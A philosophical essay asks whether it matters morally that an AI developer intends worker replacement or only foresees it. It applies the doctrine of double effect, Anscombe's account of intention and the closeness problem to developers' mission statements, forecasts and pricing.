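# Intended and Foreseen Labor Replacement: Does an AI Developer's Aim Matter Morally?

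## What is the difference between intending and foreseeing that workers will be replaced?

Labor replacement happens when a machine does work that employers used to pay people to do. Some companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) present replacement as their goal. Others expect their products to put people out of work but describe this as a side effect. Philosophers who think this difference matters usually appeal to the doctrine of double effect, the view that a harm may be permissible as a foreseen side effect of a good aim when it would not be permissible as an end or a means. Catholic moral theologians developed the doctrine mainly for questions about killing and other grave wrongs, and its use for questions about business is much more recent.

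Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, sell software to insurance companies, and both want to make insurance cheaper. Alder's software settles claims without a clerk. She plans for insurers to stop paying clerks and pass the savings on to customers. Birch's software reads every claim closely enough to catch fraud that people miss, and less fraud means lower premiums. Birch knows that insurers will let their clerks go once the software reads every claim. In each case, 4,000 clerks lose their jobs and premiums fall by the same amount.

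An intended effect is one that a person acts to bring about, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. A foreseen effect is one that a person expects but does not act to bring about. Alder intends to replace the clerks, while Birch only foresees that they will be replaced. The clerks are dismissed in both cases. Is Alder's conduct nevertheless harder to justify than Birch's?

### From self-defense to four conditions

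The doctrine is usually traced to a passage in Thomas Aquinas's thirteenth-century *Summa Theologica*. Augustine had held that a private person may not kill even to save his own life. Aquinas replied, in *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense*, that one act can have two effects, only one of which the agent intends. A man who fights off an attacker intends to stay alive and does not intend the attacker's death. Aquinas added that a defender who uses more force than he needs acts unlawfully, however good his intention. He still barred private persons from aiming to kill, but exempted soldiers and officers of the law who act for the common good.

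Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to the modern doctrine. According to Mangan's *An Historical Analysis of the Principle of Double Effect* (1949), the dispute is about what Aquinas meant by "intend". If he used the word only for a person's ultimate goal, a defender may choose the killing as a means, so long as he does not want it for its own sake. The Jesuit scholar Vicente Alonso argued for roughly that reading in 1937. Mangan thought it more reasonable that the word covers means too, since Aquinas lets public officials "intend" a killing that serves the common good.

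Aquinas's view is disputed, but in the early sixteenth century Cardinal Cajetan clearly held that people intend their ends and the means they choose, and do not intend what merely follows from pursuing the end. A doctor intends the patient's health and the medicine that restores it, but not the weakness the medicine leaves behind. Theologians applied this idea case by case until 1647, when Domingo de Santa Teresa gave what Mangan regards as the first treatment of it as a general principle. Cataldo (2022), in *The Principle of the Double Effect as Preserving Integral Goodness*, credits the Jesuit Joannes Gury with the explicit statement of its conditions in 1850.

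Mangan's own wording of the conditions has become a standard one. In substance, a person may do something that he foresees will have both a good and a bad effect if all of the following hold:

1. The action itself is good, or at least morally neutral.
2. The person intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
3. The good effect does not come about by means of the bad one.
4. The person has a reason for allowing the bad effect that is weighty enough in proportion to it.

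The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* suggests making explicit a further requirement that the agent look for less harmful alternatives and keep the harm small. Proportionality, in the full sense, covers both the weight of the reason and this effort to limit the harm.

Birch seems to pass the first three conditions. Writing fraud software isn't wrong in itself, he wants lower premiums, and premiums fall because the software catches fraud. His case then depends on whether cheaper insurance is worth 4,000 lost jobs. Alder has trouble with the third condition, because her plan lowers premiums by taking the clerks off the payroll.

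Philosophers usually test the doctrine by comparing two bomber pilots. The terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's will. The tactical bomber attacks a military target, such as a munitions factory, and knows that the bombs will also kill civilians nearby. Both want to win the war, and both will certainly kill the same number of people. Most people who consider the two cases judge that the terror bomber acts wrongly and that the tactical bomber may act permissibly.

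That judgment is widespread, but the doctrine may not explain it. Di Nucci, in *Strategic Bombing, Causal Beliefs, and Double Effect*, objects that the story omits what each pilot believes about how wars end. If both hold the same beliefs, it is puzzling that one of them sets out to kill civilians, and people may be condemning that unwarranted choice. The same objection applies to Alder and Birch. If Alder, too, believes that catching fraud would lower premiums just as much, her decision to target the clerks' wages needs an explanation, and the fault may lie in that decision. A fair comparison has to assume that each of them reasonably believes the chosen method will work and has no better one available.

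### Asking "why?" and "how?"

In real cases nobody stipulates what the developer intends, so we need a way to find out. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's method starts from what people do and does not require finding a hidden mental event. Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, defined intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, distinguishes that sense from two others. The answer to "Why do you think the cafeteria is serving french fries?" is evidence, such as a sign that said so. The answer to "Why did the lights go out?" is a cause, such as a blown fuse. In Anscombe's sense, the answer is a reason for acting, as when a man explains that he walked out of a lecture because he needed coffee.

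The same contrast separates a forecast from a plan. Alder and Birch could both say "Claims clerks will be gone in five years." The speaker is predicting if they support the sentence with evidence, such as the pace of past layoffs, and expressing an intention if they support it with reasons the result would be attractive.

Anscombe's best-known example is a man pumping water into the tank that supplies a house. He knows that somebody has poisoned the source. He moves his arm to work the pump, works the pump to fill the tank, and fills the tank to poison the people in the house. Each purpose describes the same action more broadly, and together they form a chain from the movement of his arm to his goal. Other descriptions of what he is doing are also true but aren't part of the chain, such as casting an odd shadow on the rockery or making the pump click out a rhythm.

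Ford (2017), in *The Representation of Action*, takes up Anscombe's remark that one can read such a chain backwards, as answers to the question "How?" He will poison them by filling the tank, and he will fill it by pumping. Ford argues that an observer asks why, while the person acting has to work out how. For a developer, "how?" may well be the more useful question, since a business plan consists largely of answers to it.

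When asked how she will bring premiums down, Alder would say that she will cut what insurers spend on claims by letting them stop paying clerks. Replacing the clerks is therefore one of her means. Birch would say that the software will read every file and so stop false claims. Replacing the clerks is not a step in that plan. Anscombe also supplied a check. Someone who does one thing in order to achieve another cannot keep that intention while accepting that the second will not happen. If a union contract guaranteed that every clerk would stay on the payroll, Alder could no longer claim to be building the software in order to take their wages off the insurers' books. Birch could still be building it to stop false claims.

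In these terms, both founders' end is cheaper insurance. Replacing the clerks is a means for Alder and a side effect for Birch. A developer might also pursue replacement as an end, perhaps believing that nobody should have to spend a working life on claims forms.

A person can intend an effect without wanting it. A surgeon who amputates a leg to save a patient may deeply regret the loss of the leg but still intends to remove it. Alder may likewise regret replacing the clerks and still intend to do it. A person can also be certain that an effect will follow without intending it. Anscombe (1961) gives an example in *War and Murder*: if she goes to prison rather than do something she objects to, she may know that she will lose her job, but no reasonable person would call that loss intentional.

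She was equally firm that people cannot choose their intentions by announcing them. In the same essay she attacked the practice of "directing" one's intention, which she described as making "a little speech to yourself" about what you mean to be doing. Her examples include a seventeenth-century doctrine that a servant may hold the ladder for his thieving master, provided he is only trying not to be sacked. The same doubt applies to the pumper who knows about the poison and says he was only doing his job. His answer leaves the poisoning out of his chain of reasons, but saying so does not make it true. If Alder's pricing and sales targets are all based on clerks leaving the payroll, her saying that she only wants cheaper insurance does not make their replacement a side effect.

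### A ban or a heavier burden

The doctrine of double effect has a stronger and a weaker version. The stronger, traditional Catholic version goes with an absolute prohibition on killing an innocent person as an end or a means, whatever good would come of it. Anscombe defended this version and argued that the prohibition would collapse without the distinction between intending and foreseeing. If people were as answerable for everything they foresaw as for what they did, someone who refused to commit an atrocity, knowing that a third party would kill in response, would count as a murderer for refusing.

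The weaker version of the doctrine of double effect does not ban intended harm outright. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, describes a stronger presumption against intended harm than against the same amount of merely foreseen harm. Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, describe stronger reasons not to pursue a good when the harm is intended than when it is merely foreseen. On either wording, a large enough benefit can justify an intended harm.

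Only the weaker version plausibly applies to job loss. An absolute ban makes sense for acts such as murder that are wrong whatever their results. Almost nobody thinks laying someone off is such an act, and under such a ban, every employer who bought a machine to save on wages would have acted wrongly. Anscombe herself left a large area of conduct outside the absolute prohibitions, where justice depends partly on weighing consequences.

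Suppose that, under the weaker version, cheaper insurance is just valuable enough to justify Birch in going ahead. Then the same benefit is not enough to justify Alder. A trivial benefit would justify neither and an enormous one would justify both, so intention changes the verdict only for benefits that fall between the two thresholds. The doctrine doesn't specify how far apart the thresholds are. A defender who thinks the gap is narrow could accept everything above and still find that, in nearly every case, either both Alder and Birch may go ahead or neither may. Some philosophers deny that there is any gap, and hold that a bad intention reflects badly on the agent without making the act impermissible.

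The doctrine may also not apply to job loss at all. Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, defended a weak version of it, arguing that a person who harms others by using them presumes that they are available for his purposes. But as McMahan reports, Quinn applied it only to acts that would breach someone's right whatever the intention, and he counted certain competitive acts as harmful but permissible. On this view, if Alder breaches no right of the clerks, her intention makes no moral difference. McMahan rejects the restriction. He describes a nephew who asks his rich uncle to go out in a storm, hoping that lightning will strike him. The request violates no right, but the hope still seems to change the act's moral character entirely. Monge and Hsieh (2020), in *Recovering the Logic of Double Effect for Business*, also think the reasoning applies to commerce, and use it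 to separate permissible from impermissible forms of market competition.

None of these versions excuses a harm just because nobody intended it. Thinking that they do is the most common misreading of the doctrine, and the one most likely to tempt a developer in Birch's position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a doctor who gives a lethal dose of morphine only to relieve the pain of kidney stones. The death is an unintended side effect, but the treatment is plainly indefensible. Aquinas wrote, in the article after the one on self-defense, that a man whose lawful work causes a death is guilty if he did not take due care.

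Anscombe made the same point about bombing in a pamphlet against honoring President Truman, which the University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe's Intention* reprints in part. She wrote that attacking factories and dockyards as carefully as possible is not murder, even though some innocent people will certainly die, but that unscrupulousness about the possibilities turns it into murder. The customary law of war likewise requires armies to take precautions and, where circumstances allow, to warn civilians. So Birch still has to show that cheaper insurance is worth the clerks' losses, and that he looked for ways to reduce them, such as giving longer notice.

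### Tasks, workers, jobs and harms

People who argue about AI and work often confuse four events: automating a task, replacing a worker, ending a job and dismissing an employee. A person can intend one of these without intending the rest. Suppose an insurer employs twenty claims clerks. Software automates a task when it takes over one thing the clerks do, such as checking policy numbers. All twenty may stay and spend the time saved on disputed claims. Software replaces a clerk when it does the work the insurer used to pay her to do, so that the insurer no longer pays her for it. A job ends when the post itself disappears. This often accompanies replacement, but neither requires a dismissal. The insurer may automate gradually and leave a post empty when its holder retires, or it may move a replaced clerk to another department at the same salary.

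Displacement harm is what workers suffer because of replacement, such as lost income, health, standing or purpose. It varies widely, even among workers replaced by the same software. An insurance clerk of 64 with a full pension may suffer little or nothing, while her 45-year-old colleague, in a town with no other insurer, may never earn as much again.

The distinction matters because the doctrine's conditions concern a bad effect, and neither automating a task nor replacing a worker is obviously bad apart from what replacement does to the worker. An act can also be intentional under one description and unintentional under another. In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Oedipus intentionally struck a man and, with the same blow, unintentionally struck his father. By the same reasoning, Alder intends that insurers stop paying their clerks, but her plan would work just as well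 if every clerk found a better job the next day. She can therefore say that she intends the replacement and merely foresees the harm. Whether the two can be separated this way, when the harm so reliably comes with the replacement, is an instance of what philosophers call the closeness problem.

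## What do AI developers say they are trying to do?

Alder and Birch are easy to compare because the example stipulates their plans. For real developers, the evidence starts with their mission statements, launch announcements, and executives' letters and interviews. Their remarks about work fall into five overlapping kinds. Some companies name replacement as the goal, some count the wages people now earn as potential revenue, and some measure a machine's capability against human work. Some executives expect job losses and warn of them, and some disavow replacement. Two prominent executives softened their forecasts during 2026.

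### Replacement as the goal

Mechanize, a San Francisco startup, has been the most direct about its aim. On April 17, 2025, its founders wrote in *Mechanize, Inc* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) that the company would supply the tests and training data for "the full automation of the economy". Co-founder Tamay Besiroglu promised "the full automation of all work" in a post on X, quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mechanize Aims for 'Automation of All Work'*.

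Mechanize's engineers build simulated office desktops with email inboxes, chat channels and a web browser, according to Tech Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud* (2025), which relays reporting by The New York Times. An AI agent attempts a work task in the simulation and receives a reward if it succeeds. Over many attempts, it learns to do what an office worker does. Mechanize was working with leading AI labs, which it declined to name, so any replacement of workers would happen later, when employers used the labs' models.

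Besiroglu nevertheless told an audience in San Francisco, "Our goal is to fully automate work," and said he wanted it to happen "as fast as possible". He and his co-founders want this because they expect automation to bring explosive growth and higher living standards. In a later essay, they added medical cures and an end to chronic pain. Nothing they have published suggests that they want people out of work for its own sake. Full automation is their means to abundance, which puts them in Alder's position.

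In their October essay, *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argued that AI able to do whole jobs will arrive whatever anyone decides, and that the only real choice is whether to hasten it. If they believe this, then strictly speaking they intend only to make full automation come sooner. The essay ends with a question about accelerating the inevitable and an invitation to software engineers to apply for jobs.

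When someone asked whether automating all labor was ethical, Matthew Barnett, one of Mechanize's founders, said that a much wealthier society "just outweighs the downsides of people losing their jobs". His answer covers the size of the benefit, but proportionality also requires limiting the harm. Tech Newsday reported that Mechanize had offered no detailed plan for handling job losses, only the idea that a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, could support the people affected.

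*A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) reports two more reassurances that Besiroglu gave in an interview with the news site TechCrunch. He said that wages would rise, because people would be worth more in roles that AI cannot fill, and that if wages fell, people would still have rents, dividends and government welfare. The first reassurance is hard to reconcile with the company's goal, since an economy in which machines do all the work has no such roles. The second would give little comfort to someone who owns no property or shares and would depend entirely on welfare.

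In August 2026, Mechanize's website still listed "the full automation of valuable work across the economy" as the company's long-term aim and software engineering as its current focus, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026).

By then Google was negotiating to pay about $1.5 billion for a non-exclusive license to Mechanize's technology and to hire some of its experts, as Business Insider first reported. Dina (2026), in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*, put the company's staff at about 35. Earlier that year, investors had put in $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million, about a third of the price Google was proposing.

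IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), a Chinese report of September 12 that again relays Business Insider, reports that the deal went through and dates Besiroglu's move to Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, to August. More than ten Mechanize engineers reportedly went with him. Mechanize has a new chief executive and expects to continue its other business. The report gives no final price, only the $1.5 billion from the earlier talks.

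Google acquired these training methods to improve its models at writing code, where they had fallen behind those of Anthropic and OpenAI. Mechanize's founders had built the methods to automate the economy. With the same software, one company could therefore intend to replace workers while the other merely foresees it. Google may not have adopted Mechanize's goal when it hired Besiroglu, and he may not have given it up when he accepted.

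Similar caution applies to Mechanize's backers. The launch announcement lists Nat Friedman, Daniel Gross, Patrick Collison, Dwarkesh Patel, Sholto Douglas and Marcus Abramovitch. Tech Newsday also lists Jeff Dean, then a senior AI leader at Google, but the announcement does not. Someone who invests in a company that plans to replace workers knows what the money is for, but may be aiming only at a return.

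### Replaced wages as revenue

In Mechanize's announcement, the founders also called the company's potential market "absurdly large", since workers earn a total of around $18 trillion a year in the United States and around $60 trillion worldwide. According to PYMNTS, Besiroglu estimated the market by adding up everything that people earn.

This may reveal more about developers' intentions than a slogan does, because it suggests they expect to make money by having employers spend on AI what they now spend on people. Alder's plan works the same way.

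Mechanize's wage figure alone doesn't show that the company aims to replace workers. Startups often quote the largest market they can defend, and Mechanize did not predict sales of $60 trillion. Wages can also measure the value of AI that assists workers. If software makes an employee on $100,000 a year a tenth more productive, her employer might pay up to $10,000 for it and keep her on. A company selling only that kind of software could still use the national wage bill as the base for its market. But the next paragraph of Mechanize's announcement rules out this reading, because the founders expect growth from "completely automating labor".

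Dyos groups Mechanize with three startups, Mercor, CoverzAI and Artisan, the last of which angered many people with its advertisements. These three aim to automate only particular tasks or departments, but for a person in one of those departments, the difference between automating her work and automating the economy may not matter much.

### Human work as the yardstick

The best-known statement of this kind is the charter of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, which Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates to 2018. The charter gives OpenAI's mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI says it will try to build AGI directly, but would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to do so.

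OpenAI's definition of AGI describes what a system can do, though critics sometimes quote it as a plan to replace most workers. Chess programs have outplayed every grandmaster for years, and people still earn a living from chess. OpenAI could therefore intend to build a machine that can do most paid work without intending employers to use it to cut staff.

The gap between outperforming workers and replacing them is narrow, however. Fans pay to watch a person play chess, but few insurance customers care whether a person reads their claim. The words "highly autonomous" also describe a system that works without a person guiding it, which suits replacing workers better than assisting them. The charter is therefore good evidence that OpenAI intends to build this capability and should foresee employers replacing workers if it succeeds, but weak evidence that OpenAI intends the replacement.

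The definition of AGI has since become less prominent. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but *Our principles* (Altman 2026), which chief executive Sam Altman had written that April, repeated the company's mission without the definition. Altman wrote about giving people powerful tools, and he expected them to find new ways of generating value with them. He added that governments "may need to consider new economic models" so that everyone can take part. That sentence makes most sense if he thinks wages might no longer be enough for everyone to do so, but he did not mention unemployment.

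Euronews (2026) noted another change. OpenAI had declared a primary duty to humanity in its charter, whereas Altman wrote that society must contend with each new level of capability and work out the way forward together. The newer wording leaves much of the work of adjusting to job displacement to people outside the company. Governments are arguably better placed to do this work, since no AI company can run a national unemployment system. Still, a developer cannot meet the requirement to keep harm small merely by observing that others may need to act.

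Like OpenAI's charter, Google DeepMind measures AI against human ability, but it doesn't mention paid work. Fortune (2026) describes the company as the first whose primary mission was to create AI that could rival or exceed human intelligence. The difference in wording probably matters little in practice, because a system that matched human intelligence in general would also match it in office work.

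### Job loss as a forecast

The mission statements of other large developers are even further removed from work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, states its mission as helping the world make a safe transition through transformative AI. Microsoft's is to empower every person and organization to achieve more. Elon Musk started xAI in 2023 with the stated aim of understanding the universe. None of these statements mentions job losses, though the companies' leaders have been predicting enormous ones.

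Musk told a technology conference in Paris in May 2024 that probably none of us would have a job, and that people would receive a "universal high income". A year later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Altman acknowledged in June 2025 that AI would lead to job losses, according to TechRepublic's *Mark Zuckerberg*. In February 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, predicted that the tasks of accountants, lawyers and other white-collar workers would be "fully automated by AI within the next 12 to 18 months".

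Some of these leaders later drew back. *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative* (Mousicos, 2026) collects their statements, which differ in how far they reverse the earlier forecasts. Altman said in May 2026 that he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then than it had, and that his "intuitions were just off". He was admitting an error about pace, which leaves open what happens later. Suleyman said in June that he expected AI to help white-collar workers complete their tasks, not to replace their roles altogether. His February forecast had been about tasks, so strictly he was correcting the public's inference from tasks to jobs. But the forecast was that the tasks would be "fully automated", which is an odd way to describe helping workers, and the 18 months he allowed run until August 2027.

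Mousicos counts Amodei among those who backtracked in May 2026 but does not quote him. She also says his earlier forecast covered all white-collar jobs, which is much broader than the warning he gave in 2025. Her article is therefore poor evidence that he changed his mind.

Altman withdrew his expectation of job losses because the evidence went against it, which is the right way to treat a forecast. A developer who had planned to eliminate those jobs would describe the same shortfall as a failure or a delay. Altman's wording therefore fits someone who expected the job losses but did not aim for them, though it is far from proof, because any prudent executive would choose the same words.

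A public forecast, if sincere, does establish foresight. Someone who publicly predicts mass job losses cannot later claim that nobody foresaw them, and so must show that the expected good is proportionate to that harm. Withdrawing the forecast makes this easier to show, because a person is responsible for less harm when they reasonably expect less. Companies therefore have a motive to retract forecasts even when the evidence hasn't changed. They also have a motive to make them, because predicting that AI will soon do the work of lawyers advertises AI.

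### Replacement disavowed

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, has publicly distanced himself from the aim of replacing workers. In *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter dated July 30, 2025, he wrote that Meta wanted to give everyone a personal AI far more capable than any human, to help them pursue their own goals. He contrasted this with unnamed "others in the industry" who would direct such systems centrally toward "automating all valuable work" and leave humanity living on "a dole". A year later, Mechanize described its long-term aim on its website in nearly the same terms as "automating all valuable work".

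Zuckerberg repeated the position twice in the summer of 2026. He called invention the primary purpose of superintelligence in a Wall Street Journal article, summarized in Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026). He published a longer version on August 10, and PYMNTS's *Zuckerberg’s Essay Says the Future of AI Is Personal Superintelligence* identifies its contrast between invention and automation as the core of Meta's strategy. He therefore still held his 2025 position in late 2026, if anything more firmly.

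In Meta's August letter, *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg challenged his competitors, writing that he does not understand why anyone who expects AI to eliminate most jobs "would rush to build that future". He is criticizing developers who foresee replacement and go ahead, as Birch does on a much smaller scale. Like Birch, they can still answer by showing proportionality. Zuckerberg's objection has force against anyone who issues the warning without giving that answer.

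Zuckerberg avoids this difficulty by predicting new careers, such as world builders and personal biologists, as Fore (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says the future will have an ‘abundance of jobs’*. Meta's disavowal therefore combines a stated aim, to empower individuals, with a forecast about employment. The forecast could turn out false even if the stated aim is sincere. Meta would then have caused replacement that it neither intended nor foresaw, and critics would ask whether it should have foreseen it.

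Zuckerberg's objection is also less clear than it seems. In the 2025 letter, he writes that 90 percent of people were farmers 200 years ago and credits technology with freeing them for other pursuits. Machines replaced most of that labor, and he presents the result as progress. He seems to object to central control and dependence on handouts. He has not promised that Meta's products will preserve anyone's job.

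A few smaller companies have made protecting workers' economic position their purpose. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine founded Workshop Labs after publishing *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays about what happens when governments and companies no longer need people's labor. They feared that the powerful would then lose their reason to invest in ordinary people, much as some oil-rich states neglect their citizens. Their remedy was personal AI that learns from an individual's own knowledge and stays under that person's control. This goes further than Meta's letters, because the aim is to keep people economically useful. The risk is that an employer could use a model that has learned what a clerk knows to replace her, so much depends on whether she really controls it.

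### What such texts can prove

Companies seldom publish these documents mainly to describe their intentions accurately. People usually trust a statement more when making it harms the speaker, and Mechanize's announcement seems to pass that test. It brought Besiroglu a wave of online abuse, including from a campaigner who called him a traitor. But being open about replacing workers also helped the company appeal to investors, by presenting the market as vast, and to ambitious engineers, by presenting the work as important. The company needed both groups.

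Disavowals raise the opposite problem, because few companies lose anything by saying that they want to empower people. Jeremy Daly's *The Future is for Everyone*, a commentary that borrows the title of Zuckerberg's letter, calls the letter "a shareholder letter dressed up as a humanitarian manifesto". PPC Land, a marketing trade site, found that the letter's 6,542 words never include "advertising", although advertising brought Meta $59.36 billion in a single quarter. The omission doesn't show that Zuckerberg is insincere about jobs, but it means that he describes the company's purpose at length without touching on how it earns its money, which is where someone asking Anscombe's "How?" would look first.

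Meta's products have also spread beyond the personal assistants and smart glasses of the 2025 letter. IBTimes UK's *Mark Zuckerberg Rebrands AI as 'Superintelligence' Drawing Supervillain Climate Backlash* (2026) reported in September that Meta had announced an AI platform for businesses. The platform may help employees or replace them, depending on what it does and how customers use it. But a company that sells AI to employers can no longer defend its aims just by saying that it puts AI in the hands of individuals.

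Mission statements also change. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares successive versions of the mission that OpenAI reported and finds that a revision for 2024 replaced several sentences with one. A scholar of nonprofit organizations, writing for The Fletcher School, noted that the word "safely" disappeared as OpenAI shifted toward profit. Anyone using a mission statement as evidence should therefore use the version in force when the company made the decision at issue.

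A developer's mission occasionally has legal consequences. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, explains that the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured a commitment that OpenAI's directors will consider only the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity when they decide matters of safety and security. The mission doesn't specify how to weigh the harm of displacing workers, and the commitment doesn't cover ordinary commercial decisions, such as which jobs to automate first.

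A developer's pricing is often better evidence of its aims than its statements are. Suppose an insurer has 100 claims clerks and pays a developer $50 a month for each clerk who uses its software. The developer takes in $5,000 a month, and loses half of that if the insurer lets 50 clerks go. If the developer instead charges $2 for every claim the software settles without a clerk, its income rises as the clerks' share of the work falls. A developer that bases its sales forecasts on charging per claim can hardly call replacing the clerks a side effect. Charging per clerk is more reassuring but not conclusive, since the developer can still promise the insurer that it will soon need fewer clerks.

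## Is the workers' loss part of the developer's plan or a side effect of it?

A developer's prices may show that it is counting on clerks being replaced, but they don't show which of the clerks' losses its plan depends on. One way to find out is to ask, for each loss, whether the plan would still work without it. Monge and Hsieh ask a similar question about payday lending: does any part of the plan fail if the bad effect does not occur?

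Suppose a payday lender lends $300 for two weeks, until the borrower's next paycheck, for a fee of $45. A borrower who cannot repay may put off the debt for another two weeks by paying the fee again. Someone who does this seven times has paid $360 in fees and still owes the $300. Suppose too that the shop, the staff and the bad debts cost the lender $100 per customer. It then loses $55 on anyone who repays on time, so it needs a good number of customers to get stuck. Their trouble is one of its means of staying in business, however sincerely it says that it helps people through a bad month. A lender that covered its costs with a single fee could call the same trouble a side effect. Monge and Hsieh argue that reasoning about double effect helps to explain what is exploitative about payday lending.

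### What the saving depends on

Suppose a retailer pays 100 support staff $40,000 a year each, $4 million in total, and a developer offers it an AI agent that can answer customers without them for $1.5 million a year. Replacing all the staff would save the retailer $2.5 million a year. If it bought the agent and kept everyone on, it would spend $5.5 million, which is $1.5 million more than before. It saves nothing until it has cut 38 of the 100 salaries. Ending the staff's pay is therefore one of the retailer's means of saving money, even if it says it only wanted to spend less.

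Now suppose that all 100 workers start equally good jobs the next morning. The retailer still saves its $2.5 million, so by the plan-failure test displacement harm is a side effect, as it was for Alder. The lunch sales lost by the sandwich shop across the road are also a side effect.

The plan does not require dismissals either, because the retailer would save just as much by moving some of the staff into warehouse jobs it was about to fill anyway at similar wages.

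The developer wants $1.5 million a year, and it gets the money because the retailer can stop paying wages. If the retailer kept everyone, it would have little reason to renew the contract. The replacement is therefore a means for the developer too, unless enough buyers want the agent for something else. A shop that has never answered customers at night, for example, might buy it to cover those hours, and no one there would lose any pay.

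A tool might instead draft replies for the staff to check, so that each of them handles 25% more customers. If the retailer's customers ask the same number of questions as before, 80 people can do the work of 100. If questions rise by 10%, the retailer needs 88 people, and if they rise by 25%, it needs all 100. The developer can sell its tool in all three cases. It may foresee that a retailer with flat sales will cut 20 posts, but its plan doesn't fail if the retailer cuts none.

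The retailer may have a different plan for the same tool. If its sales are flat and it buys the tool to save the $800,000 that 20 people earn, then ending their pay is its means of saving money, even though the developer designed the tool to assist them. If the developer's sales team promised that the retailer could shrink its support staff by a fifth, the developer shares that plan. Growth doesn't remove every loss. If customers ask 25% more questions, the retailer's current staff lose nothing, but it doesn't hire the 25 people it would have needed without the tool.

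These results depend on demand, which the developer usually can't control and may not know. But it can check what it has told its customers and investors to expect. If its forecasts assume that its customers will grow, that is at least some evidence that it wasn't counting on job cuts.

### The bomber who needs nobody dead

Employers and developers can easily use the plan-failure test to argue that they don't intend any hardship, but the terror bomber can defend himself in the same way.

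The philosopher Jonathan Bennett pointed out that the bomber needs the civilians only to seem dead until the enemy surrenders. McMahan adds that if they all hid in deep shelters until then, without their government knowing, the plan would succeed even though nobody died. Under the test, the deaths would therefore count as a side effect, which Bennett himself later called a "mad result".

An intention can be narrowed like this in almost any case. In *Plans and their Accomplishment*, a man follows instructions to break into a zoo at night and kill the first mammal he sees, which turns out to be the zookeeper. He argues that he meant to kill a mammal, and that its being human was irrelevant to him. Stuchlik (2021) explains in *The Closeness Problem* that intentions can be so fine-grained that in nearly any situation an agent can cause harm without intending it. The doctrine of double effect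 would then condemn almost nothing, unless its defenders could say which harms are too close to what the agent intends to count as incidental.

Delaney's *Two Cheers for "Closeness"* describes the pattern that worries critics, in which a bad effect that someone seemed to intend turns out to be a neutral effect that he intends and a bad one that he only foresees. The retailer's defense fits this pattern. According to that defense, the retailer intends only to remove a salary from its expenses, which is neutral in itself, and merely foresees the hardship that follows.

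Fitzpatrick (2006), in *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"*, answers in two stages. The first is to ask how the bomber means to make people appear dead. He means to do it by killing them, so he has mistaken one of his means for a side effect. He would be just as satisfied if a miracle left everyone merely unconscious, which shows only that he doesn't want the deaths for their own sake and that other methods are conceivable. He had no knock-out bombs, and he chose killing as his method.

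This exposes a weakness in the plan-failure test. Imagining the effect away can distinguish an end from everything else, but it can miss a means that the agent is using. The remedy is to consider the agent's actual method when applying the test. The retailer will save $2.5 million by no longer paying 100 people, and it will stop paying them by giving them notice or by leaving posts empty as people resign. The hardship comes after these steps and causes none of them. Unlike the bomber, who kills people to make them look dead, the retailer does not impoverish people to get them off the payroll.

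Some employers use distress as a means. An employer that made work unbearable so that staff would resign and lose their severance pay would be relying on their misery to save money, and the harm would be part of its plan.

### Lost pay and what follows from it

A better reply for the bomber is that he intended only to hit people hard enough to make them look dead, and that their deaths were a further effect. Asking "how?" no longer refutes him, because killing people is not a step toward hitting them. The same gap appears in a well-known case from Philippa Foot. A large man stuck in the mouth of a cave traps some explorers inside, and they blow him up with dynamite. They then explain that they wanted him in small pieces but did not want him dead.

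Fitzpatrick thinks that such replies fail when one state of affairs constitutes the other rather than merely causing it. A man's being blown to bits, for example, is what his being killed consists in. But if someone turns a runaway trolley onto a side track, where it kills a person, the turn causes the death and is no part of what the death consists in, so whoever turns the trolley can intend the turn and merely foresee the death.

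On this account, the retailer cannot intend the saving and merely foresee that its staff lose their pay, because the $4 million it saves is the same $4 million they stop receiving. But eviction, depression or ten years on lower wages would be further events with causes of their own, and the retailer can foresee them without intending them. Fitzpatrick compares this to a woman who cuts an attacker with a knife on Monday to distract him while she escapes, knowing that nobody will be there to stop the bleeding. He dies on Tuesday. She intends the cut but may only foresee the death.

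Fitzpatrick finds the same structure in Bennett's example of a politician who destabilizes a union in December to prevent a strike at Christmas, foreseeing that the union will eventually fall apart. The collapse may not be part of the plan, since the politician cares only about preventing the strike. Fitzpatrick adds that we can still condemn the politician for doing something that would foreseeably destroy the union.

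Fitzpatrick's plank example comes closest to a lost wage. Someone who needs a plank pulls it out from under another person, who falls. The person who pulled it has no use for the fall. Likewise, the retailer wants the $40,000, and a worker who can move straight into another job suffers no comparable harm. Fitzpatrick doubts that not intending the fall would do much to excuse the person who pulled the plank, given what people owe one another. The retailer's case is also harder because a wage, unlike the plank, exists only because somebody is earning it.

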